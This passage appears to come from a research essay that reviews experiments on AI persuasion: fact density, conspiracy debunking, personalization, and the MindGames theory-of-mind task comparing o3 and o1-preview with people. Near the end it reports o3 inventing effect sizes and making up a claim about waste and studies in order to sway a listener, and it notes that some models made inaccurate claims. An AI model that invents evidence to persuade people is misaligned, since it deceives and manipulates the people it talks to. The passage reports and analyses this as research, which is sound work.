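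False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Telling one model to make facts up did not significantly increase persuasion, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run short of true ones.

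### Taking the facts away

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which offered each of them evidence against the theory they held. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because influential theories hold that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist counterevidence.

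*Just the Facts* (2026) followed this up by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. An earlier version of the paper describes eight variants, tested on 1,297 people. The effect was clearly weaker in only one variant, where the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. In another, the model had no instruction to persuade and could only supply relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the original version of the conversation.

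*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that AI models persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence. The models argued for one of the two leading candidates before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. PsyPost reports that the models were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have been more on their guard than voters who come across a chatbot by accident.

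These experiments are better evidence that facts matter than a count of claims is, because participants were randomly assigned to conversations with or without facts. A weakness is that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, as Chen and colleagues argue. Someone who asks why the model thinks a theory is false may lose patience if it gives no reason.

The experiments also didn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of their fit with the listener. In the conspiracy studies, people explained what they believed and why, and the model responded to those beliefs and reasons. One person may think the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave, and another because of the radiation in space, so they need different facts. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that earlier attempts at debunking had to guess what people believed.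 He also told MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than the researchers had thought, as long as it relates to people's beliefs. That condition is plausible, but to test it, the researchers would have had to give some believers good evidence against a version of the theory that those believers didn't hold.

### Asking for more facts

If models persuade by giving facts, prompting them to give more facts should make them more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues on 12,988 Americans in August 2025 and another 6,157 in November. The issues were in-state tuition for immigrants and a $15 minimum wage. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took the side it argued for.

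| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, the information prompt was no better than the plain one. It made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive, by more than chance would easily explain. The drop for GPT-5 was larger, though the November estimates are much less precise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok, but the August gains for those models were under one point and could easily be due to chance.

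Chen and colleagues may have found no overall gain because they tested only two issues, compared with Hackenburg's 707, or because one study measured the change in the share of people who agree and the other measured the change in average agreement. These differences don't explain why the same prompt helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-4.1. The effect evidently depends on the model, so neither result necessarily holds for models released since.

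Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini read batches of transcripts from November and suggest why some conversations worked better than others, which produced a list of ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy.

Calls to action, such as urging the person to ring their state representative, had the strongest link with persuasion. Each extra point on that rating went with 0.38 points more change on a five-point opinion scale. Named sources and numbers had no detectable link with persuasion at all. Rebutting the person went with less persuasion (−0.33), and so did hedging (−0.12). The other six strategies all went with more:

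- asking about the person's situation
- replying to the person's particular claims
- offering a compromise
- affirming the person's feelings
- treating the issue as a problem to solve together
- appealing to moral values

This list is not reliable as advice, because the listener's opinion affects which strategy a chatbot uses. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a call to a representative when someone has already been persuaded, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps disagreeing. Research by Lin and colleagues shows that such rankings can mislead. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that an analysis of the strategies in Lin's first three experiments ranked personalization as the most effective. In a fourth experiment, some participants got a chatbot that did not personalize its answers, and its persuasive effect did not differ significantly from that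 of the chatbot that did.

### What a profile adds to a conversation

An AI persuader may still need to know what the listener thinks, even though the effects of personalization are small. A model without a profile can learn this from what the listener types. If a woman opposes a new railway because of the cost, she may well say so in her first message, and the model can then talk about the cost. Hackenburg's 0.43 points are the gain from giving a model information in advance, on top of whatever it learns in the conversation.

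An experiment that only adds or removes listener profiles can't show how much reasoning about the listener contributes to persuasion. Suppose that the right argument for each listener is worth 3 points more than a standard one, and that a chatbot without a profile works out which one to use 85 percent of the time. A perfect profile would then help with only the remaining 15 percent of listeners, adding 0.45 points on average. The profile would add the same 0.45 points if the right argument were worth only 0.45 points more and the chatbot never found it without a profile. Reasoning about the listener adds a good deal in the first case and hardly anything in the second.

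The formula for the gain from tailoring doesn't apply to this comparison, because a chatbot that answers objections already does some tailoring without a profile.

Single messages avoid this problem because the listener can't reply. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on what schools should teach (1,819). Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and politics. The two kinds of message changed opinions by similar amounts. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any advantage from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

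This is good evidence that demographic and political facts add little to a message's persuasiveness. It is weaker evidence about whether knowing a person's reasons would help, because those facts may not reveal them. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some harder-to-obtain piece of background information might matter more.

An experiment on responsiveness would have to hold the amount of information constant. Two groups could have equally long chats with a model that draws on the same set of facts. In one group, the model would choose each fact after reading the listener's latest message. In the other, it would politely acknowledge each message but present facts chosen for someone else. Any difference in persuasion would come from choosing facts to suit the listener. None of these studies made that comparison.

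### Conversation against a single message

Comparisons between conversations and fixed texts come closest to answering this question. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. The messages moved people by about 7 points, and conversation added another 2.9 to 3.6 points. But in experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case was about as persuasive as a generic message.

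The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle's treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation had made a 3-point effect 41 to 52 percent larger, it would have added 1.2 to 1.6 points, which the experiments could easily have missed. Argyle's participants also spent a few minutes at most chatting, compared with an average of nine minutes in Hackenburg's study.

If conversation does help, the reason may be that it has room for more material, rather than that the model responds to the listener. Chen's chatbots wrote a median of 614 words in chats of about seven turns, three times the length of Hackenburg's fixed message. But if each claim adds 0.3 points, a conversation would need ten to twelve more claims than the message to explain the whole gap. The average conversation in Hackenburg's study had only 5.6 claims, although some models made many more. So extra claims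 may be only part of the explanation. Responsiveness could also contribute, as could the effort of typing replies, which makes people pay attention.

In one of the four treatments in Argyle's experiments, GPT-4 conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. It responded to whatever the participant brought up and offered no new information or arguments. This was often the least persuasive treatment, and it had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Hackenburg's deep canvassing prompt also produced poor results. Together, these findings suggest that getting people to talk about their views does little to persuade them unless the model also offers information or arguments.

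### When tailoring helped and when it didn't

Several other experiments have found that profiles do help. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate with GPT-4 or with another person. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports that GPT-4 changed people's agreement more often than human debaters did when it had demographic information about its opponent. GPT-4 differs from human debaters in many other ways, so isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without a profile. Salvi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without one. According to Yazan and colleagues, personalization worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

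In a more tightly controlled test, Rahman and colleagues asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers fixed in advance which ranking the model would argue for. In half the chats, the model connected its points to the participant's values and circumstances, such as their age, income and occupation. In these chats, 59 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent in the others, and they moved further towards the model's ranking. Matching the model's manner of speaking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

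Every version of the model had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so the profile helped a model that could already respond to the listener. This is the best evidence that a profile can add something to a conversation. However, participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the model's recommendation by the same amount with or without the profile, which weakens the evidence.

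Yazan and colleagues found the opposite. Their 407 participants read about an invented city where experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were too cautious, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. In the tailored version, the model explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Tailoring alone made the model less persuasive by about 7 points on a 0–100 scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone with praise and emojis alone reduced persuasiveness by about as much. A model that was both warm and tailored was roughly as persuasive as one that was neither. People's decisions about the budget did not differ detectably between versions.

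The difference probably depends in part on whether the personal facts are relevant to the choice. Someone's age and income affect how much risk they should take with their savings, but comparing a flood barrier to an audit doesn't teach an accountant anything about floods. Yazan and colleagues point out that the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything relevant to the budget. When they controlled for length and readability, the effect of tailoring was no longer significant.

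In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 813 people in China, in which a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek argued for genetically modified food using different kinds of personal information. Giving the chatbot only demographic facts about a participant, or only the participant's beliefs about the risks, did not make it clearly more persuasive than a generic chatbot. Giving it both did, but mainly among people who already took a positive view of the risks, so it would have done little to reassure worried shoppers.

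A longer acquaintance doesn't seem to make much difference either. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations for one group, had the results of a long survey about their lives for another, and had no information about the third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, and personalization made no difference to that.

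After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. Akbulut and colleagues think the chatbot's instructions to personalize its answers may explain the difference. The chatbot knowing too much about people can't be the whole reason, because the version with a memory had nothing to remember yet. The study is only indirect evidence about persuasion, since the chatbot was giving advice rather than arguing for a fixed position.

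### Are facts rhetoric?

Dense, untailored information counts as rhetoric in the sense used here, even though in everyday speech "rhetoric" often means style without substance. A model that gives everyone the same 25 facts about immigration is using a technique, just as someone who gives the vegan stock speech is.

Hackenburg's models may have tailored their information to the listener. The information prompt was the same for everyone, but the model could choose facts that answered what the listener had said. A single conversation could contain both kinds of persuasion, with a stock opening full of statistics followed by a reply to the listener's own objection. We can't tell from the number of claims how much of each kind a conversation contained.

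The count also doesn't show whether people weighed the claims or took their number as a cue. Hardly anyone can check 25 claims in nine minutes. An experiment modelled on Petty and colleagues' exam study could test this. Every version of a chatbot would make 20 true claims, but in some versions most of the claims would have little to do with the issue. If those versions persuaded people just as well, people would be taking the number of claims as a cue. That result wouldn't settle whether the technique is manipulative.

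## Who can persuade a listener moved only by the right information?

Moore and colleagues built the MindGames task around a simple program, or bot, that responds only to particular facts. Supplying a great many facts gives a persuader an advantage with listeners who are impressed by quantity, but not with this bot. The wrong facts can lead it to a choice the persuader doesn't want.

### The game

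The persuader has to get the bot to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader sees all nine, but the bot starts with only five. The researchers also assign the bot values, which determine whether it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute.

One scenario is about whether a school should stop serving meat. The table shows a game that fits the researchers' rules, with a bot set to favor all three attributes. For the bot, each improvement adds 1 point and each harm subtracts 1. "Missing" marks the facts it lacks at the start.

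| | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | +1 (missing) | −1 | +1 |
| Proposal B | +1 (missing) | +1 (missing) | 0 |
| Proposal C | 0 | +1 | −1 (missing) |

The bot adds up the points it knows about and picks the proposal with the highest total. In a tie, it keeps the one it preferred first. The persuader wants the bot to pick proposal A.

| Facts the bot has | A | B | C | Choice |
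|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Then: A helps the budget | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| Then: C is bad for animals | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Then: B helps the budget | 1 | 1 | 0 | A (tie) |
| Then: B widens student choice | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader should disclose the first two missing facts and stop. The bot stays with C if the persuader says nothing and moves to B if the persuader discloses everything. Praising A alone produces only a tie. Moore and colleagues used a program to generate 10,000 games with this structure and drew 100 at random.

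Which facts to disclose depends on the bot's values. If it disliked all three attributes, every point would change sign, so the same two facts would make A look worse and C look better. In one published conversation, the researchers had assigned the bot a dislike of student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness, so a persuader who assumed ordinary values would have made the wrong case.

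The persuader sends eight messages of up to 300 characters. After each one, GPT-4o classifies whether the message disclosed any facts or asked what the bot knows or values, and the bot gives a scripted reply. The bot repeats any disclosed facts and answers questions truthfully, but it never volunteers information. It believes the persuader's facts without considering why the persuader has said nothing about B. If the persuader appeals to emotion or authority, the bot replies only that it is perfectly rational.

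In the revealed condition, the persuader's screen shows the bot's values and the five facts it has, so one well-chosen message can win the game. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask the bot for this information. In both conditions, the persuader reads beforehand that the other player will choose whatever best fits its likes and dislikes given what it knows, and that it may not know all the facts.

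### What chance would achieve

A choice among three proposals might suggest a one-in-three chance of success. The real chance is much lower, because the bot starts with a different favourite and full information leads it to another one. To estimate it, Moore and colleagues imagine a persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. The probability of winning is

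P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

Each random pick has a 7/9 chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, so all n picks avoid them with probability (7/9)ⁿ. The bracket gives the chance that n picks from the remaining seven facts include both necessary ones. For each necessary fact, it subtracts from 1 the chance that the fact never comes up, (6/7)ⁿ. Cases where both facts are missing are subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once.

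With two picks, the persuader wins 2.5 percent of the time. The rate peaks at about 7.5 percent (0.221 × 0.340) with six picks and falls below 1 percent by twenty, when the persuader has almost certainly revealed a harmful fact. The researchers rounded up and tested the first results against a rate of 10 percent.

Under the formula, disclosing either harmful fact loses the game, which is too strict for the school game. Disclosing one of B's missing advantages only ties B with A, and the bot keeps A if it has already switched to it. Someone who disclosed eight random facts, one at a time, would win about 13 percent of the time, even if every tie the rule doesn't settle counted as a loss.

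A persuader could also win the school game without knowing the bot's values, by asking which proposal the bot prefers and then disclosing everything about A and C and nothing about B. This strategy would fail in games where one of the harmful facts is a drawback of A, but because it can win other games, beating chance doesn't prove that a persuader has modelled the listener. Moore and colleagues say that their baseline doesn't rule out simple rules of thumb.

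### People and o3

Together, 124 people played about 200 games in each condition, with a $1 bonus for each win. Moore and colleagues later compared the players' results with those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Persuader | Bot's knowledge and values | Games won | Questions per game | Disclosures per game |
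|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People | Revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| o3 | Revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |

People clearly beat o3 in the hidden condition but clearly lost to it in the revealed one. The contrast is sharper when we consider the number of disclosures. By the formula, two or three random disclosures would win 2 to 5 percent of games, so people, who won 29 percent, must have chosen their facts with some care. Five random disclosures would win about 7 percent, close to o3's rate. This comparison is rough because it uses averages over many different games.

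In one published conversation from the hidden condition, o3 began by praising proposal A for speeding up the development of language models and raising public trust in them, both of which went against the bot's values. o3 sent three messages like this before asking about those values. After the bot answered, o3 invented sizes for the effects, including a ten-unit change in safety, to give A the best total. The bot's choice didn't depend on such numbers, and it didn't switch.

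A human winner in the same condition asked which proposal the bot was choosing, then what it liked and disliked, but never asked directly what it knew. The player then compared A with the bot's favourite on two attributes, and the bot switched.

### The earlier model and four changes to the game

In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues compared the same human results with those of o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI. O1-preview won 78 percent of games in the revealed condition.

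The success rate of o1-preview in the hidden condition is unclear because the published figures disagree. Moore and colleagues report that people did 11 points better, which implies a rate of about 18 percent. They also report that o1-preview gained 68 points when the bot's states were revealed, which implies 10 percent, and elsewhere they put its usual rate at 20 percent. Their statistical tests fit 18 percent best, since they report a gap between people and the model of 2.75 standard errors. With about 200 games each, a gap between people's 29 percent and 18 percent would be about 2.6 standard errors, and a gap between 29 and 10 percent would be about 4.6.

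If the 18 percent figure is right, o1-preview won three times as often as the newer o3. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between o1-preview and their 10 percent baseline, but winning 18 percent of 200 games is unlikely to be luck unless the wins were concentrated in a few scenarios.

o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. People had won no games after one message, but 20 percent after three and 29 percent after eight. The model did about as well after one message as after eight, so it gained little from the conversation. In about an eighth of hidden games, the bot learned too much to be won back. That can't explain most of the model's losses, so the model must often have failed to convey the two necessary facts.

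The researchers then tried four versions of the hidden condition on models, with 20 games each:

- A scientist needs an automated screening system to approve an experiment, and the instructions avoid words such as "think" and "believe".
- The instructions include a hint that the persuader might ask about the other player's preferences and knowledge.
- The model first sees an example of a perfectly played game.
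- The model picks its moves from a fixed menu, which lists each kind of question and disclosure, instead of writing freely.

All four led o1-preview to ask about the bot's states more thoroughly. Its success rate rose to 60 percent with the example and 80 percent with the menu, about as high as in the revealed condition. The samples are small, but even the bottom of the 95 percent interval around 80 percent (about 58 to 92) is far above 20. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, improved only with the menu. The hint did not improve the models' results.

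The models not built for extended reasoning, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models, also asked more questions in these versions of the game but won no more often. They had won at most 20 percent of games even in the revealed condition, so the answers helped them little.

### Does the failure point to an associative model?

Moore and colleagues infer that o3 has an associative model of the listener and that people have a causal one. They argue that a persuader can succeed by matching facts to likes when the screen shows the bot's values. When the values are hidden, the persuader must notice what information is missing, ask for it and judge when there is enough to act on, and they think this requires a causal model. They also point out that o3 changed its behaviour less than people did when the states were hidden, asking 1.4 more questions per game compared with 2.7 more for people.

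Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models can't directly test how a model adapts to a new partner. In MindGames, though, the persuader has to adapt to succeed consistently, because the bot's knowledge and values change from game to game.

But in the revealed condition, the persuader has to do more than match disclosures to what the bot likes. In the school game, B's missing advantages suit the bot as well as A's does, so disclosing everything the bot would like would lead it to choose B. To win reliably, the persuader has to work out what the bot would choose after each possible disclosure, which calls for a causal model. The researchers also drew the combinations of knowledge and values at random, so o3 could hardly have learned a ready-made answer for each. Its 65 percent is therefore some evidence that it can use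 a causal model of a listener.

The result is weaker evidence that o3 understands people, because the instructions explained how the other player's choice depends on its likes, its dislikes and the facts it has. The persuader only had to do the arithmetic. o3 might do this very well and still have little idea why a real parent opposes a vegetarian menu.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach, testing whether language models have a coherent and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour across different situations. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. This supports the general suspicion about language models, but GPT-4o did badly in both conditions of MindGames, so the conclusion may not apply to o3.

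### Failing to ask

A simpler explanation is that the models could use what they learned about the bot but didn't try to learn it. The experiments with o1-preview support this. An example of good play, in which a persuader asked questions first and then disclosed very little, tripled o1-preview's success rate. The menu of permitted moves quadrupled it. The menu shouldn't have helped so much if o1-preview had been unable to connect the bot's beliefs and desires with the bot's choice.

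The menu changed several things at once, however. It listed the available moves, let the model ask about everything in one message, and meant that GPT-4o no longer had to interpret the model's words. Moore and colleagues gave these versions only to models, so nobody knows how much people would have gained from the menu.

They reply that asking the right questions is part of theory of mind, because it implies an accurate model of the listener. This is partly right, as the example of the daughter and her widowed father showed. But a persuader's failure to ask may also have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* that developers typically train language models to answer questions. The models may therefore supply information by default.

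The explanation needs adjusting for o3, which asked 4.7 questions per game. Moore and colleagues (2026) divide the task into eliciting the listener's mental states and computing what to disclose, and suggest that o3 is good at computing but fails at eliciting. It might ask its questions too late, after making a disclosure it can't take back, or ask about only one of the three attributes. It might also get the answers it needs but fail to use them.

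A small change to the game would separate these explanations. The researchers could make o3 spend its first two messages asking what the bot knows and values, and allow disclosures only after that. If o3 then won about 65 percent of games, its problem would be not asking early and thoroughly enough. If it still won only 6 percent, it would be failing to use answers from conversation, even though it could use the same information when it appeared on a screen.

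### Planning without a mind to read

The models might also be bad at planning to gather information of any kind. Unlike the revealed condition, the hidden condition requires the persuader to ask questions, remember the answers and decide when to stop asking before choosing what to disclose. A persuader who is bad at this would fail even if the missing information had nothing to do with anyone's mind.

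Grand and colleagues studied another game, a version of Battleship in which one player fires at hidden ships and can first ask yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. A question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. About 15 percent of GPT-4o's questions and over 18 percent of those from Meta's Llama 4 Scout had no chance of revealing anything new. When the researchers added a procedure that chose informative questions and good shots, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against human players rose from 8 percent to 82 percent.

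Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, had models guess a secret four-digit number. After each guess, the model received a count of how many digits were right and how many of those were in the right place. Even with 25 rounds, GPT-4o found the number in 35 percent of games, far less often than people did.

Neither game requires modeling a mind, so a weakness at gathering information can produce failures much like those in MindGames. This seriously weakens the inference from o3's failure that it has an associative model of minds. But GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average human player in Battleship, so the weakness is not universal, and neither study shows that o3 had the same difficulties as GPT-4o.

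The version of MindGames with the automated screening system is close to the control needed to separate planning from theory of mind, but it changes only the story and the wording. The researchers would also need to run it with the system's rules both revealed and hidden, and to test people as well as models. If o3 showed the same large gap between the two conditions in this version, its problem would be with hidden information in general. If the gap appeared only when the listener had beliefs and desires, that would favour Moore and colleagues' explanation.

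### An unhelpful listener

People usually help each other in conversation. A listener who doesn't like a proposal will often say why, so the persuader knows what to ask about next. The bot breaks this convention by answering only what the persuader asks and repeating stock phrases. Language models learn from text written by people who follow the convention, so they may rely on hints that the bot never gives.

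This probably explains part of o3's failure. The model did much better when people took the bot's place, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those people could also respond to arguments that would not have moved the bot. Human persuaders won 29 percent of their games against the same unhelpful bot, so it was possible to question it. They may just have realised sooner than o3 that the bot would tell them nothing unless they asked.

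### Misread messages

GPT-4o's mistakes in classifying messages could also have made persuaders lose games. If it missed a disclosure, the bot would not take the disclosed fact into account, and if it missed a question, the bot would not answer it. To check GPT-4o's accuracy, a person labelled 74 messages from across the experiments. Its labels matched the person's 89 percent of the time for disclosures and 95 percent for questions.

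These figures are less reassuring than they look because many of the messages contained neither a disclosure nor a question. GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages with disclosures and 3 of the 17 with questions. The check also covered only whether a message disclosed something, not whether GPT-4o identified the right fact.

Classifier errors may have lowered everyone's scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain o3's fall from 65 to 6 percent. Missed disclosures can't explain it, because o3 had to make disclosures in both conditions and still won 65 percent of games in one of them. Missed questions could have hurt o3 more in the hidden condition, the only one where a persuader needs answers, but GPT-4o recognised 4.7 of o3's questions per game, so the bot was usually answering o3.

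### Why people gained nothing from knowing more

Human players won 22 percent of games when they could see the bot's knowledge and values, and 29 percent when they couldn't. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07), but there is no sign of the improvement Moore and colleagues had predicted.

One reason is that the bot tells anyone who asks what it knows and likes. A player in the hidden condition can use two messages to get all the information shown in the revealed condition, and still have six left. Players who thought to ask therefore had little to gain from seeing it on the screen.

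The hard part that remained was choosing which facts to disclose. Moore and colleagues say a player has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, possibly the nine facts, the five that the bot already has and its three values. A model can work through every combination before it replies. A person playing for a dollar is less likely to do that, and the researchers suspect that many players didn't fully read or understand the instructions. Some people lost every game and others won all five, so the averages may hide a benefit for players who understood the task.

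Asking may even have made the calculation easier, because the bot replies with a ranking when a player asks which proposal it prefers. The player can disclose a fact, ask again and stop as soon as the bot ranks A first. Players in the revealed condition could do this too, but they asked about half as many questions, perhaps because the screen seemed to tell them everything they needed. If some people won this way, part of their success came from trial and error rather than from a causal model of the bot.

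The comparison between the two conditions also has a flaw. The researchers first ran them at the same time, but had to rerun the revealed condition later because of an error. So the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to what was on the screen, such as how carefully they read the instructions.

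## Why did the model that failed that test persuade people?

Moore and colleagues next replaced the bot with human listeners. In Experiment 2, each listener saw five facts about the proposals and a list of assigned likes and dislikes, and could earn a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. The listener picked a proposal, exchanged messages with either o3 or another participant without knowing which, and then picked again. In Experiment 3, listeners chose by their own values. They had said in a survey whether they wanted each attribute, such as the health of marine ecosystems, to increase, decrease or stay the same, and persuaders in the revealed condition saw their answers.

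| Listener's values | Knowledge and values | Won by o3 | Won by human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned (Experiment 2) | Hidden | 51% of 43 games | 34% of 44 games |
| Assigned (Experiment 2) | Revealed | 66% of 35 games | 35% of 62 games |
| Their own (Experiment 3) | Hidden | 43% of 23 games | 37% of 57 games |
| Their own (Experiment 3) | Revealed | 94% of 18 games | 54% of 48 games |

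o3 won 6 percent of its games when it had to persuade a bot whose knowledge and values were hidden, but about half when it had to persuade people. Random disclosure wins at most 7.5 percent. In the hidden condition, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58), but in the revealed condition it was clearly ahead.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Moore and colleagues wrote that language models outperformed human persuaders across all conditions. In the current version, they say o3 matched or exceeded human performance, which fits these numbers better.

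### The excluded games

The researchers dropped every game in which the listener's first choice, made before any message arrived, didn't fit the listener's values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in Experiment 2 and 224 of 370 in Experiment 3. In Experiment 3, they dropped the most games from listeners who talked to o3, 125 out of 166. o3's 94 percent is therefore 17 wins out of 18, with a 95 percent interval of about 74 to 99 percent.

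The rule is reasonable because a listener who ignores the values can't show whether the right facts would have changed the choice, and some of these listeners may have picked the persuader's proposal before anyone tried to persuade them. But some of the results depend on it. When Moore and colleagues put the games back, o3's lead in the revealed condition remained in both experiments. In Experiment 3, however, its improvement from 43 to 94 percent was no longer significant (p = 0.13), and its previously negligible lead over human persuaders in the hidden condition became significant (p = 0.007).

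It is uncertain whether o3 outperforms human persuaders when it can't see what the listener thinks, and how much it gains from seeing it. It is much more certain that o3 is far better at persuading people than it was at persuading the bot.

### What the bot would have chosen

To find out why, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts each persuader disclosed. In the hidden condition of Experiment 2, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in one of o3's 43 games and one of the human persuaders' 44, or about 2 percent for both. In the revealed condition, it would have done so in 17 percent of o3's games and none of the human persuaders'. In Experiment 3, with both conditions combined, it would have done so in 12 percent of o3's games and 4 percent of the human persuaders'. The actual win rates in that experiment were 66 percent for o3 and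 45 percent for human persuaders.

People were evidently responding to something that would not have persuaded the bot. The 2 percent is a poor measure of the persuaders' ability, though, because the bot took no part in these conversations. Once a listener has agreed, the persuader has no reason to disclose the second fact that the bot would need. When they actually faced the bot, human persuaders won 29 percent of their hidden games, and o3 won 65 percent of its revealed games.

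GPT-4o's mistakes in spotting disclosures matter less. In the manual check, it caught 76 percent of disclosures. If it caught each of the two necessary facts at that rate, independently of the other, it would catch both 58 percent of the time, and the true figure would be closer to 4 percent than to 2.

### Fewer questions from everyone

In the hidden condition of Experiment 2, o3 asked its listeners almost nothing. In Experiment 3, it used much the same approach that had failed against the bot, but asked fewer questions, 0.6 per game instead of 4.7. It disclosed 5.1 of the nine facts.

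Human persuaders changed even more. They had asked the bot 6.1 questions per game, but in the hidden condition of Experiment 3, where the listener was a person, they asked 1.3 and disclosed 2.6 facts. Their games with the bot had shown that they could question a listener. Moore and colleagues suggest that planning around someone's mental states is tiring, so people do it only when nothing easier works.

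This shows that a persuader can win people over in this game without the questioning that the bot required. Success at persuading people is therefore not evidence that a model or a person has a planning theory of mind. The result doesn't show what did persuade the listeners, and several explanations are possible.

### Listeners who volunteer what they want

One reason to ask fewer questions is that people say what they think without being asked. As the number of questions fell, listeners still revealed about as much as before, and those who talked to o3 in the hidden condition revealed more. In one published conversation about school lunches, the listener began by naming a favourite proposal and soon explained that it was good for animals and left students plenty of choice. The bot would have told o3 this only if asked.

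Having a talkative listener would help o3 more than it helped people, because it removes the part of the task that o3 was bad at. Human persuaders still have to work out which facts to disclose.

Moore and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. If persuaders had used what listeners volunteered to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too, but the facts they used almost never would have.

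That argument holds for the nine facts in the game, but a persuader can use what a listener reveals in other ways. In the school conversation, o3 replied that the extra choice would lead to waste, which would cancel out most of the savings, and cited studies on children faced with too many options. Nothing in the game mentions waste, so o3 made this up, but the reply answered this listener's particular reason for preferring the other proposal. The bot would have ignored the reply, so in the comparison with the bot it counts as a success without any reasoning about the listener. By the definition used here, the reply was dishonest but still at least partly persuasion by reasoning about the listener.

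### Ties and choices that suit both sides

In a tie, the bot keeps its earlier favourite, so in the school game it stayed with C when praise for A only made the two equal. A person might well switch, because her partner wants A and, as far as she knows, she loses nothing by choosing it. The researchers didn't tell listeners how to break ties, and in Experiment 2 they gave listeners an on-screen instruction to listen to the other player to help them choose.

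Moore and colleagues compared listeners' choices in Experiment 2 with the bot's:

| Listener's choice compared with the bot's | Share of games |
|---|---|
| The same | 61% |
| Different, but worth as much on the facts disclosed | 20% |
| Different, and worth more on all nine facts | 19% |
| Different, and worth less on all nine facts | 0% |

Persuaders won about 45 percent of all games in Experiment 2 and would have won about 4 percent against the bot, a gap of roughly 40 points. Listeners and the bot disagreed in 39 percent of games, so nearly every disagreement must have favored the persuader. In about half of the disagreements, two options were tied, so the persuader needed only to give the listener some reason to prefer one of them, and a polite request might have been enough.

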